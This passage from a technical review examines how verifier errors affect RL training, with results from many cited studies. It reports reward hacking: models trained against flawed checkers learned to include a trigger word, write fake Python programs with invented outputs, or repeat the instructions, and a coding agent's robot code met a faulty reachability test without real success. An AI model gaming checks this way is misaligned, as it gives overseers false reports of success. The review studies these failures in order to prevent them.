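The direction of change matches the model in every row. Training with the detector from the worked example, which has a J of 0.7, produced 73% of the gain achieved without detector errors. But accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment supports the claim about speed but does not test the claim about the endpoint.

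The collapse at −0.1 was much faster than such a small J would suggest. One possible reason, according to Rad and colleagues, is that a failing model writes longer answers that run past the length limit, which the training software scores as zero. This would add false negatives and push J further down.

Of the two detectors with a J of 0.3, the one that rejected 70% of successes did better than the one that accepted 70% of failures. The early-stage speeds in Rad and colleagues' model fit this result better than the late-stage speeds they connect it to, which favour the detector that did worse, the one without false negatives. At a success rate of 12.8%, the gap $J/\tilde\sigma$ is 1.56 for the detector that rejects too much and 0.68 for the one that accepts too much. In groups of eight the difference shrinks to roughly 25%, but it still favours the detector that rejects too much. False positives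 may therefore be the more harmful error while a policy mostly fails, and false negatives once it mostly succeeds.

### Whole groups and single attempts

In the basic model, it makes no difference whether the detector's errors on several attempts at the same task are independent. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that it does matter under GRPO. They trained language models on 374 MBPP programming problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and compared two conditions that both had J = 0.8. In one, they flipped each attempt's result independently with 10% probability. In the other, they flipped all 16 results together with 10% probability, making a new random draw each time the problem came up.

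The scores below are the average share of unit tests passed on 90 other problems, minus a small penalty for answers without a code block. GLM4 9B is an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

| Model and checkpoint | No flips | Whole groups flipped | Single attempts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, best | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3 8B, final | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.863 |
| GLM4 9B, best | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.866 |
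| GLM4 9B, final | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.835 |

Flipping single attempts did more harm in every comparison. These conditions had only two runs for Qwen and one for GLM, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Flipping every score in a group reverses the sign of each advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$, or J, times the true one, even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all 16 attempts in a group succeed, flipping every score gives them all a 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Flipping only one score leaves 15 attempts accepted and one rejected, and the rejected attempt gets an advantage of −3.87 although it also succeeded. The resulting updates cancel out over time, but they add noise to groups from which the policy has nothing to learn.

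Under whole-group flipping, Qwen3 8B's average score over two late checkpoints fell only slightly at first, from 0.890 without flips to 0.884 with 20% of groups flipped and 0.870 with 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, where J is 0.2, the score fell to 0.806.

At a 50% flip rate, where J is 0, the average score late in training was 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487, and the runs varied greatly. The rewards still carried some information because the researchers did not flip the penalty for missing code. This may explain why the same runs averaged 0.599 at their best.

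Real detectors probably lie between the two conditions. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of answer checkers in which errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though the question's difficulty may account for part of this. A real detector is unlikely to accept every failure on a task and reject every success. It more often accepts or rejects every attempt, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal from that group. The experiments also drew new errors each time a task was encountered, so they provide little evidence about a detector that misjudges the same task every time.

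### Flipped verdicts in mathematics

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the verdicts on all attempts at some of the training questions. They used PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each attempt with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with verdicts flipped on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.85% without flips. With 50% flipped, the model did not learn.

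With 40% of questions flipped, the average J is only 0.2. On a flipped question J is −1, so the rewards favour wrong answers, and a model that treated each question separately would get worse at the flipped ones. The result suggests that what the model learns on one question carries over to others, so the correctly judged majority determines the overall direction of learning.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed in the same experiments when 30% of questions were flipped. The average J was 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. A positive average J therefore does not guarantee improvement in practice.

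El Mansouri and colleagues found large losses even for some Qwen models. They flipped verdicts on single answers and trained with Dr. GRPO. The table gives their results on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems) without their proposed correction.

| Model and test | No flips | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 71.1% | 69.4% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 48.4% |
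| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 60.1% | 59.8% | 53.0% | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | – | 39.7% | – | 34.2% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | – | 51.0% | – | 52.6% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | – | 39.5% | – | 24.9% | – |

On GSM8K, the losses grow steadily as J falls. On MATH, at a J of 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27.4, so J alone does not predict the size of the loss. In another test, Qwen3-0.6B trained on GSM8K with ordinary GRPO at a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 78.4% without flips.

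The training setup probably contributed to the larger losses. It included a penalty for moving away from the starting policy and a fixed number of passes through the data, and it left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one batch of attempts can change the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Single-answer flips may also do more damage than whole-question flips, as they did in programming. These differences could explain why Lv and colleagues saw a loss of 4 points at a J of 0.2 while El Mansouri and colleagues saw much larger losses at higher values of J.

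### Models that improve on random rewards

Some language models get better at mathematics even when the rewards are random. Random rewards have a J of 0, so in theory they should produce no improvement. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues in which Qwen models learned from incorrect rewards, and later papers have tried to explain why uninformative rewards can help. If some models improve whatever the verdicts are, a good score after noisy training is weak evidence that the training method works despite noise.

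One proposed explanation is contamination: the model saw the test problems, or close copies of them, before this training began. Any further training might then help it recall the answers. If so, scores on familiar benchmarks hide the damage that detector errors do, and noise experiments need problems that the model can't have seen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) acknowledges that the MATH problems may have contaminated Qwen2.5-Math, but disputes this explanation for its own experiments. None of its training datasets appears among the sources that the model's developers listed, although that list may be incomplete.

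*Exploration vs Exploitation* attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to clipping. Without clipping, a random reward is as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, so the effects cancel on average. Clipping upsets this balance once the policy has moved far enough from the one that produced the answers. According to the paper, the updates then mainly change the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its answers are. Less variety can improve a model whose most likely answer is usually right, but it would make a model whose most likely answer is usually wrong converge on a poor answer.

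If clipping is responsible, part of the gain in a noisy run comes from the training algorithm, not the detector, so the same detector could appear harmless in one setup and damaging in another. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping has no important effect when the update steps are small, so the two accounts may apply to different settings.

A third explanation is that the model already has the ability and almost any training brings it out. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards improved both models it tested on two kinds of logic task. It concludes that robustness depends on how well a model's existing abilities match the task, and argues that contamination alone cannot explain the pattern.

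*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested more directly how the starting model affects training. When two starting models were trained on identical answers with random rewards, one changed much more than the other. Another experiment used strings of random tokens as inputs, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply between the two conditions, although the rewards contained no information in either.

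If this explanation is right, noise tolerance depends partly on the starting model, and a result from Qwen on mathematics may not hold for another model or for a task that the policy can barely do. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an experiment with wrong answer keys. For each corrupted problem, the experimenters sampled 96 answers from the model and used its most common wrong answer as the key. These errors are systematic, which makes them a harsher test than random flips. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the keys were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards during training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers.

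The three explanations are compatible, and the evidence for the third seems strongest because it covers several models and tasks beyond mathematics. Under all three, researchers can check how much of a gain depends on the detector by training the same model with a J of 0. In the programming experiment of Rad and colleagues, the model gained 0.6 points with random verdicts and 8.0 with perfect ones, so nearly all the improvement depended on the verdicts. The Qwen model of Lv and colleagues learned nothing at 50% flips, so its large gain at 40% also required information from the detector. El Mansouri and colleagues report no run with a J of 0, so the share of their models' scores that would have remained with random rewards is unknown.

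Labels presumed wrong can also contain useful information, because some of them are correct by accident. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) challenges claims that models trained on "100% incorrect" answers perform only 5% worse than models trained on clean data. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang that used a model's own wrong answers as labels. Of these labels, 16.4% turned out to be correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer.

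## False successes the agent learns to produce

If the policy can repeat a behaviour that the detector wrongly counts as a success, it earns reward each time, so training makes that behaviour more common. The measured success rate then rises while the real one stalls or falls.

### How a trick takes over

Suppose a robot is learning to insert a peg, and its detector accepts any attempt that ends with the gripper covering the hole. In eight early attempts, the robot inserts the peg once, visibly fails six times, and once misses but happens to stop with its gripper over the hole. The detector accepts both the insertion and the miss that covers the hole. GRPO gives each of those two attempts an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six −0.58, so the policy becomes more likely to insert the peg and also more likely to cover the hole without inserting the peg.

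The table follows this invented example through two later groups of eight.

| Stage | Real insertions | Hole covered, peg outside | Visible failures | Accepted | Really succeeded | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 1 | 6 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.86 |
| Middle | 1 | 4 | 3 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0.43 |
| Late | 0 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

A trick that earns the same reward as a real success could still win if the agent uses it more often. In the model of Rad and colleagues, when several correct methods earn the same reward, the most common one eventually displaces the others. The same should hold for a trick, because the update depends only on the detector's verdicts. Tricks are also often easier to generalise. A real insertion needs a slightly different movement for each position of the peg and hole, while covering the hole takes much the same movement every time, so the updates from different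 attempts reinforce each other.

Once all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and nothing pushes the policy back towards real insertions.

This detector accepts every real insertion, so its J can't fall below 0, yet the policy doesn't improve. The rule that a positive J brings improvement assumes that all failures are equally likely to pass. When one kind of failure always passes and the others never do, the policy can raise its reward by replacing the other failures with the kind that passes.

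### One word in a checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted tricks like this in an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two open language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 256 answers, four per question.

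The table gives first-attempt accuracy on 500 new questions. Each row below the first is a separately trained pair of models.

| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
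| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while one that accepted a single word lowered it by 85 points.

The models learned to write what looked like a Python program, rather than just add the word "python" to their usual answers. They then invented an output without running the program, and in one example the answer was −33.054 instead of 79.637. When the word was "Certainly", they opened with it and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Every such answer passed, so training provided little incentive to improve the arithmetic.

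The "Certainly" model became less reliable but kept most of its ability to answer the questions. Given 16 attempts per question, the Qwen version found the right answer at least once for 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with a perfect checker and 4.0% for the "python" version.

Accepting near misses also led to a plateau. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so most groups had uniform scores and the model learned nothing from them.

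### Why some tricks are worse than others

The two words led to different outcomes because they came with different habits. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a feature $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the feature and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that answer $y_i$ would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means that answers with the feature are right more often than other answers to the same questions, and a negative value means that they are right less often.

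To test whether this predicts the outcome, the researchers sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained model and listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of them. They trained a separate OLMo model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. In each run, the checker accepted any answer that contained that run's phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

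| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

"Reason step by" and "Let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but "Reason step by" was twice as common at the start. It comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" disappeared from the answers, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. A rare trick probably fails to take over because it appears in few groups and so spreads slowly. By the time it could dominate, correct answers have become common and earn the same reward.

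Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread whether they were rare or common, because they appeared with correct answers. They then produced a plateau.

The checker's initial error rate predicts little of this damage. OLMo got about 84% of questions wrong before training, so "reason step by" can have appeared in at most about 15% of its wrong answers. Training with that initial FPR of at most 15% ended in collapse, while random errors at an FPR of 50% lowered the score by only 6 points. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. This lowered the initial FPR but made the final models worse, especially OLMo. Errors on both sides keep the answers centred on the right value, whereas errors on one side reward the model for consistently guessing too high or too low.

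Whether a detector is exploitable also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. Near misses harmed this model more than the others. It could already produce answers that were almost right, and its accuracy fell during training unless the checker's tolerance was as tight as 0.01%.

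### Tricks that work only sometimes

When the checker accepted answers containing "python" 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower than with a perfect checker but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. When the checker accepted these answers 50% of the time, the models did not exploit the word, and training was only slightly delayed.

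The average rewards may explain this. A wrong answer with the word earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earns 1. Once the policy gets more than half the questions right, the trick scores below the group's average and training suppresses it. This happens later if the trick works 80% of the time, and never if it always works. If this explanation is right, an unreliable trick is most dangerous on tasks where the policy can't yet reach a high success rate legitimately.

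Some tricks are hard for models to perform. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting any answer whose length fell within a certain range. In most of these runs, the false positive rate stayed below 0.3 and the rule only delayed training. The models exploited the rule most when the range was near 300 tokens (the units in which a language model reads and writes text), about the length their answers reached under a perfect checker anyway.

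Systematic false negatives are less dangerous because the policy can learn to avoid the feature that triggers them, and then only real success earns a reward. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language-identification program. Both then improved at arithmetic, though after a long delay. The policy can avoid false negatives this way only if it controls the feature that triggers them. If a detector rejects every attempt at a certain kind of task, the policy can't learn that task from the detector's rewards.

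The same broad patterns appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the flaws were artificial, and a real checker may have several at once.

Checkers with natural flaws have produced similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker for logic puzzles that tested only whether a model labelled the given cases correctly. Some trained models listed the labels one by one instead of finding the general rule. Measured and true reward began to diverge at about step 250 of training. Policies trained against language-model judges have also converged on empty or formulaic responses that the judge accepts, though sometimes only with certain seeds.

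### Overoptimisation before pass-or-fail rewards

Earlier work on graded scores had already found that measured and true reward can diverge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgment and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones.

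They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. The true score, counted from its starting value, followed one curve under reinforcement learning and another when the reward model simply picked the best of $n$ answers:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{BoN}} - \beta_{\text{BoN}}\,d).$$

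The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much the true score gains at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both curves rise and then fall, with peaks at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$ and $d = \alpha_{\text{BoN}}/(2\beta_{\text{BoN}})$, where their derivatives are zero. Beyond the peak, more optimisation lowers the true score even as the measured score keeps rising. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which made it possible to predict the decline for a given setup.

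Later work on pass-or-fail verdicts has found less regular behaviour. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, true success sometimes levelled off and sometimes dropped almost to zero, depending on which feature the checker wrongly accepted. Gupta and Joshi also cite a theoretical result that the accuracy an imperfect verifier can reach when choosing among many answers depends on how it behaves when it accepts almost no wrong answers, and small-scale measurements can't predict that.

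### Rewards from images and instructions

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied agents that received rewards from vision-language models in three game worlds: the survival game Crafter, the Atari platform game Montezuma's Revenge, and a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch objects in the right order. The agents already received a reward for reaching a goal, but this happened rarely. For more guidance, a vision-language model compared recent images with a written instruction and gave the agent a larger reward the more closely they matched.

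The table compares two such reward models with no extra reward and with DEIR, a bonus for encountering something new. The scores summarise success rates on many subtasks, and higher is better.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R, based on the latest image | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
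| ELLM-, based on changes over time | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

The vision-language rewards did not help in any of the games, and they clearly hurt in Minigrid and Crafter. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs. The models also gave high scores to recordings played backwards, instructions with "do not" added, and recordings of only the first half of a two-part task. An agent can therefore earn much of the reward by doing only the easy part of an instruction.

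The reward models had a precision of about 0.98 on test data from Crafter, but the agents still did badly. The test recordings came from expert players, whereas an agent in training produces many kinds of failure that experts don't. The poor results can't be attributed to the reward models' errors alone, because Huang and colleagues found that the fixed list of instructions also held the agent back by not covering events such as a zombie attack.

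A controlled comparison of the two kinds of error used a reward model with access to the game's internal state, damaged in two ways. One version failed to reward a certain percentage of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at false locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false positives lowered the agents' final scores more than the false negatives did. The result doesn't show how harmful each false positive was relative to each false negative, because a given percentage of a map may contain many more places than the same percentage of a list of subgoals, and the two agents may therefore have met very different numbers of errors.

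### The argument that false positives cost more

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which builds on work by Cheng and colleagues on learning with hints. It treats the extra reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of how much reward the agent can still earn from state $s$. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ would earn $V^*(s)$ from there. The gap between the best policy and the agent's policy $\pi$ has two parts. One is the agent's failure to master the task with the added rewards, and the argument sets this aside. The other is the bias caused by the hints, which satisfies

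$$\text{Bias} \le (1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\right]\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, a smaller $\beta$ gives the hints more weight, and $\tilde V^*$ is the best achievable value when the reward includes the hints.

The first sum covers states the best policy would visit. Hints that are too low make it larger, so false negatives do harm too. The second sum covers states the agent visits. The hints are pessimistic everywhere if no hint exceeds the immediate reward plus the discounted hint for the next state under the best action. In that case, the second sum can't be positive, and the first alone bounds the bias.

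A single false positive can break this condition. The hint at that state is higher than anything the agent can earn from it, so the second sum can become positive. That sum can also grow through feedback, because a falsely attractive state draws the agent back and may lead it to others like it. A missed reward in a state the agent never visits doesn't affect its path in this way.

The argument has several weak points:

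- It compares upper limits on the bias, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee a greater loss. For hints that are too high, the paper derives no explicit limit at all.
- It assumes that the agent's current state shows whether it has followed an instruction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous basis for extending the result to reward models that judge a whole sequence of actions, such as ELLM-.
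- Their tasks were long and had very rare rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. They note that a reward for a partly correct attempt can sometimes help exploration.

The feedback step is the most convincing part of the argument, and it matches what happened with the planted keywords. The argument supports preferring strict detectors on long tasks with rare rewards, but it does not show that false positives are always worse than false negatives.

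### A robot that parked at the edge of reach

A robot can exploit an error in a physical measurement, just as a language model can exploit a word. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) had coding agents rewrite the software of a simulated kitchen robot over 123 rounds. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. An evaluator judged each step, and the agents used its diagnoses to decide what to change.

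For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the arm. The agents' code learned to park the robot so that the object was at the edge of this sphere. In hundreds of recorded successes, the object was within a millimetre of the limit, and the arm could not reach it in the grasp that followed.

People had written this evaluator by hand, and the agents edited code instead of training a policy, so the gradual takeover described above did not occur in the same form. Selection still worked similarly, because changes that passed the faulty test survived whether or not they helped with the next step. The agents' definition of reachability was wrong, but they met it exactly, and nothing suggests that they intended to cheat.

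The robot never completed the fridge task, but the faulty sphere was only one obstacle. In the last twenty rounds, three of the four test scenes failed because the robot could not identify the top shelf. Most of the apparent successes at an easier task, putting an object in the sink, were accidents in which the robot dropped the object and it fell in. The experiment was a single long run without a control, so it can't show how much progress the robot would have made with a better evaluator.

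### Systematic errors without a trick

Not every recurring false positive leads to a takeover. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming problems from MBPP. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per problem, which some incorrect programs passed. The other group used roughly a hundred extra tests per problem. Both groups used five seeds and 400 steps of GRPO.

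The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new problems the models trained with them were only 0.20 points worse than those trained with the extra tests (90% confidence interval from 0.42 better to 0.74 worse). Answers to the new problems were also scored with the extra tests, which if anything should have favoured the models trained with those tests.

A wrong program that passed the leaky tests would pass every time, but the share of false positives was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. In the largest category of error, all 55 wrong programs were different. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one problem is useless for the next, so training had no shared pattern to reinforce, whereas the word "python" worked on every question.

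Fewer wrong programs were also accepted than the false positive count suggests, since only about half of the accepted false positives were actually wrong. Two other models of about the same size gave similar results, but Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. A more capable model might find a shortcut that works across many problems.

Wrong answer keys are another kind of systematic error, and they do more damage. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 mathematics problems whose keys were the model's own wrong answers, after removing correct answers that had been mistaken for wrong ones. With such a key, the checker rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, so its TPR is 0, and its J is negative whenever the model gives that wrong answer.

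The model exploited these errors in the sense that it received 149% more reward on average during training than with correct keys, because it already tended to make the mistakes that were now rewarded. But it finished 9.0 points below the model trained on correct keys on MATH-500, and 8.5 to 10.0 points below it on two sets of competition problems.

A negative J would predict collapse, but the model's first-attempt accuracy stayed slightly above that of the untrained model. It did solve fewer problems when allowed several attempts. Learning to repeat its own mistake on one problem doesn't teach the model a mistake that applies to all the others. Training that rewarded only the correct answer format did as well or better, so the small gain over the untrained model probably had little to do with the mathematics. Training with random numbers as answer keys left the model well below its starting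 point.

Human mistakes in answer keys also harm training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The leaky programming tests probably did less harm because they still accepted most correct programs, whereas a model trained with a wrong key gets no reward for the right answer.

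## How wrong labels carry over from one training round to the next

In filtered imitation, a policy that has copied a failure that the detector accepted also makes the attempts for the next round, so one wrong verdict can affect all later rounds. Random errors tend to fade because a failure that passes once will probably not pass again, but failures that the detector always accepts persist and can end up as the only failures left.

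### Two idealised calculations

Suppose a policy succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its attempts. Accepted successes then make up $s \cdot \text{TPR}$ of all attempts, and accepted failures make up $(1-s) \cdot \text{FPR}$. Precision is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\text{TPR}}{s\,\text{TPR} + (1-s)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Dividing precision by one minus precision gives the odds that an accepted attempt succeeded:

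$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Each round of exact copying multiplies the policy's odds of success by TPR/FPR, as described earlier, so the effect compounds over several rounds. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time and the detector has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9 and each round multiplies them by 9. The success rate rises to 50% after one round, 90% after two and about 99% after three.

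This calculation assumes that the FPR stays at 0.1, which requires every failure to have the same chance of passing in every round. Suppose instead that 30% of attempts succeed, 5% fail in a way that the detector always accepts, and the detector rejects the remaining 65%. The accepted attempts include 30 successes for every 5 failures, so an agent that copies them exactly succeeds 30/35 of the time, or about 86%. In the next round the detector accepts every attempt, so filtering has no effect and the success rate stays at about 86% in all later rounds.

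The detector in the first row of the table starts with the same TPR and FPR but makes its errors at random. The detector in the last row has the blind spot and also rejects 10% of successes at random.

| Detector | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random false positives | 30% | 85.7% | 98.8% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| Blind spot | 30% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
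| Blind spot, and 10% of successes rejected | 30% | 84.4% | 82.9% | 81.4% | 67.7% |

One round of training is not enough to distinguish the first two detectors. In the last row, the false negatives turn the plateau into a slow decline because the detector accepts the blind-spot failures more often than real successes.

Both calculations are illustrations, not experimental results, and they leave out several things:

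- Data is finite, so a skill that the policy rarely shows may be missing from the accepted attempts.
- Copying is imperfect, and a small deviation can turn a copied success into a failure.
- The trained policy can behave in new ways. It may solve tasks that it never solved before, or fail in ways that the detector has never encountered.
- Repeated copying reduces variety, which leaves later rounds with less to select from.

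### Robots that stop improving with correct labels

Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, first tried filtered imitation on folding a sock in half. Their policy succeeded about 30% of the time after 250 human demonstrations. A scripted detector that judged the sock's shape and area had false-positive and false-negative rates of about 20% each. By the formula above, its precision would be about 63%, so more than a third of accepted attempts would be failures.

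A learned classifier was not much better. It trained on 200 demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled attempts, and it still made errors on about 15% of its validation data. One common failure, a Z-shaped double fold, is hard to recognise without depth information. The researchers gave up on the sock task, so the study doesn't show how these errors would have affected training.

The researchers moved to tasks with reliable labels. On real robots, the tasks were hanging a roll of tape on a hook and putting a nut on a peg. The detector checked the colour of a few pixels at the hook or peg and whether the gripper was open, and its error rate was close to zero. For simulated tasks, the simulator supplied the labels. In each round, they trained a new policy on an equal mix of human demonstrations and the latest accepted attempts.

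| Task | Human demonstrations | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can into basket, simulated | 2 | 16.5% | 45.5% | 60% | 78% |
| Soup can into basket, simulated | 5 | 54.5% | 84% | 82.5% | 82% |
| Book into caddy, simulated | 5 | 51.5% | 64% | 74.3% | 72% |
| Square nut onto peg, simulated | 50 | 44.5% | 38.5% | 36% | 35% |
| Tape onto hook, real | 20 | 44% | 55% | 50% | – |
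| Nut onto peg, real | 50 | 47% | 57% | 46% | – |

With perfect labels, a policy that exactly copied the successful trials would succeed every time after one round. None of these policies came close, and most stopped improving after one or two rounds. The second-round drops on the real robots could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 100 trials. In the simulated square-nut task, the robot still moved the nut in nearly every late trial but inserted it less often. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that small variations in the copied movements matter most at bottlenecks such as insertion.

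Another likely cause of a plateau in a robot's success rate is that accepted attempts come mostly from situations the policy already handles. In their review of self-improving robots, Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot that collects more of the grasps it already makes well. In the tape task, adding 320 accepted attempts to 20 human demonstrations left the success rate below 50%, while using 50 human demonstrations raised it to 80%. A plateau alone therefore does not show that the detector is at fault.

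### What a wrong example costs

Isolating the effect of wrong labels requires changing the precision while holding everything else fixed. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with programming problems in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. They briefly trained Qwen3-4B on 300 solved problems, after which it solved 20.4% of 470 new problems at the first attempt. They then built training sets of 1,300 programs that the model had written and varied the precision, meaning the share of programs that passed every hidden test. The results are averages over 23 training seeds.

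| Precision of the training set | Gain in first-attempt accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision, with the 25% precision set producing 26% of the full gain. A wrong program seems to have done little harm beyond taking the place of a correct one. If a policy with a 20.4% success rate had instead copied that set exactly, its success rate would have risen only to 25%, about 6% of the gain from copying a perfect set.

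Training on wrong programs can still cause harm that first-attempt accuracy doesn't measure. In a related comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained the model on valid programs that each failed at least one test. Its first-attempt accuracy hardly changed, but the share of problems it solved within eight attempts fell by 3.16 points. Every training set also contained the same correct reference solutions, which may have limited the harm.

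False negatives had almost no effect in these experiments. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem changed the result by 0.03 points, as long as the training set stayed the same size. This agrees with the precision formula, because a detector with no false positives has a precision of 1 whatever its TPR. False negatives do mean that the policy has to make more attempts to fill the training set.

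### When selection rescues bad data

If the correct examples in its training data follow a simple rule, a policy may learn the rule and not reproduce the errors. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) analyses an extreme case of this. Model collapse is the decline in performance that can follow when a model trains on model-generated data. In the paper's theory, a generator assigns one of two labels to each example and gets a fraction $p$ wrong. A verifier then filters the examples, and a linear classifier learns from those it keeps.

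With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if $p$ is below a breakdown point

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \text{FPR}/\text{TPR}},$$

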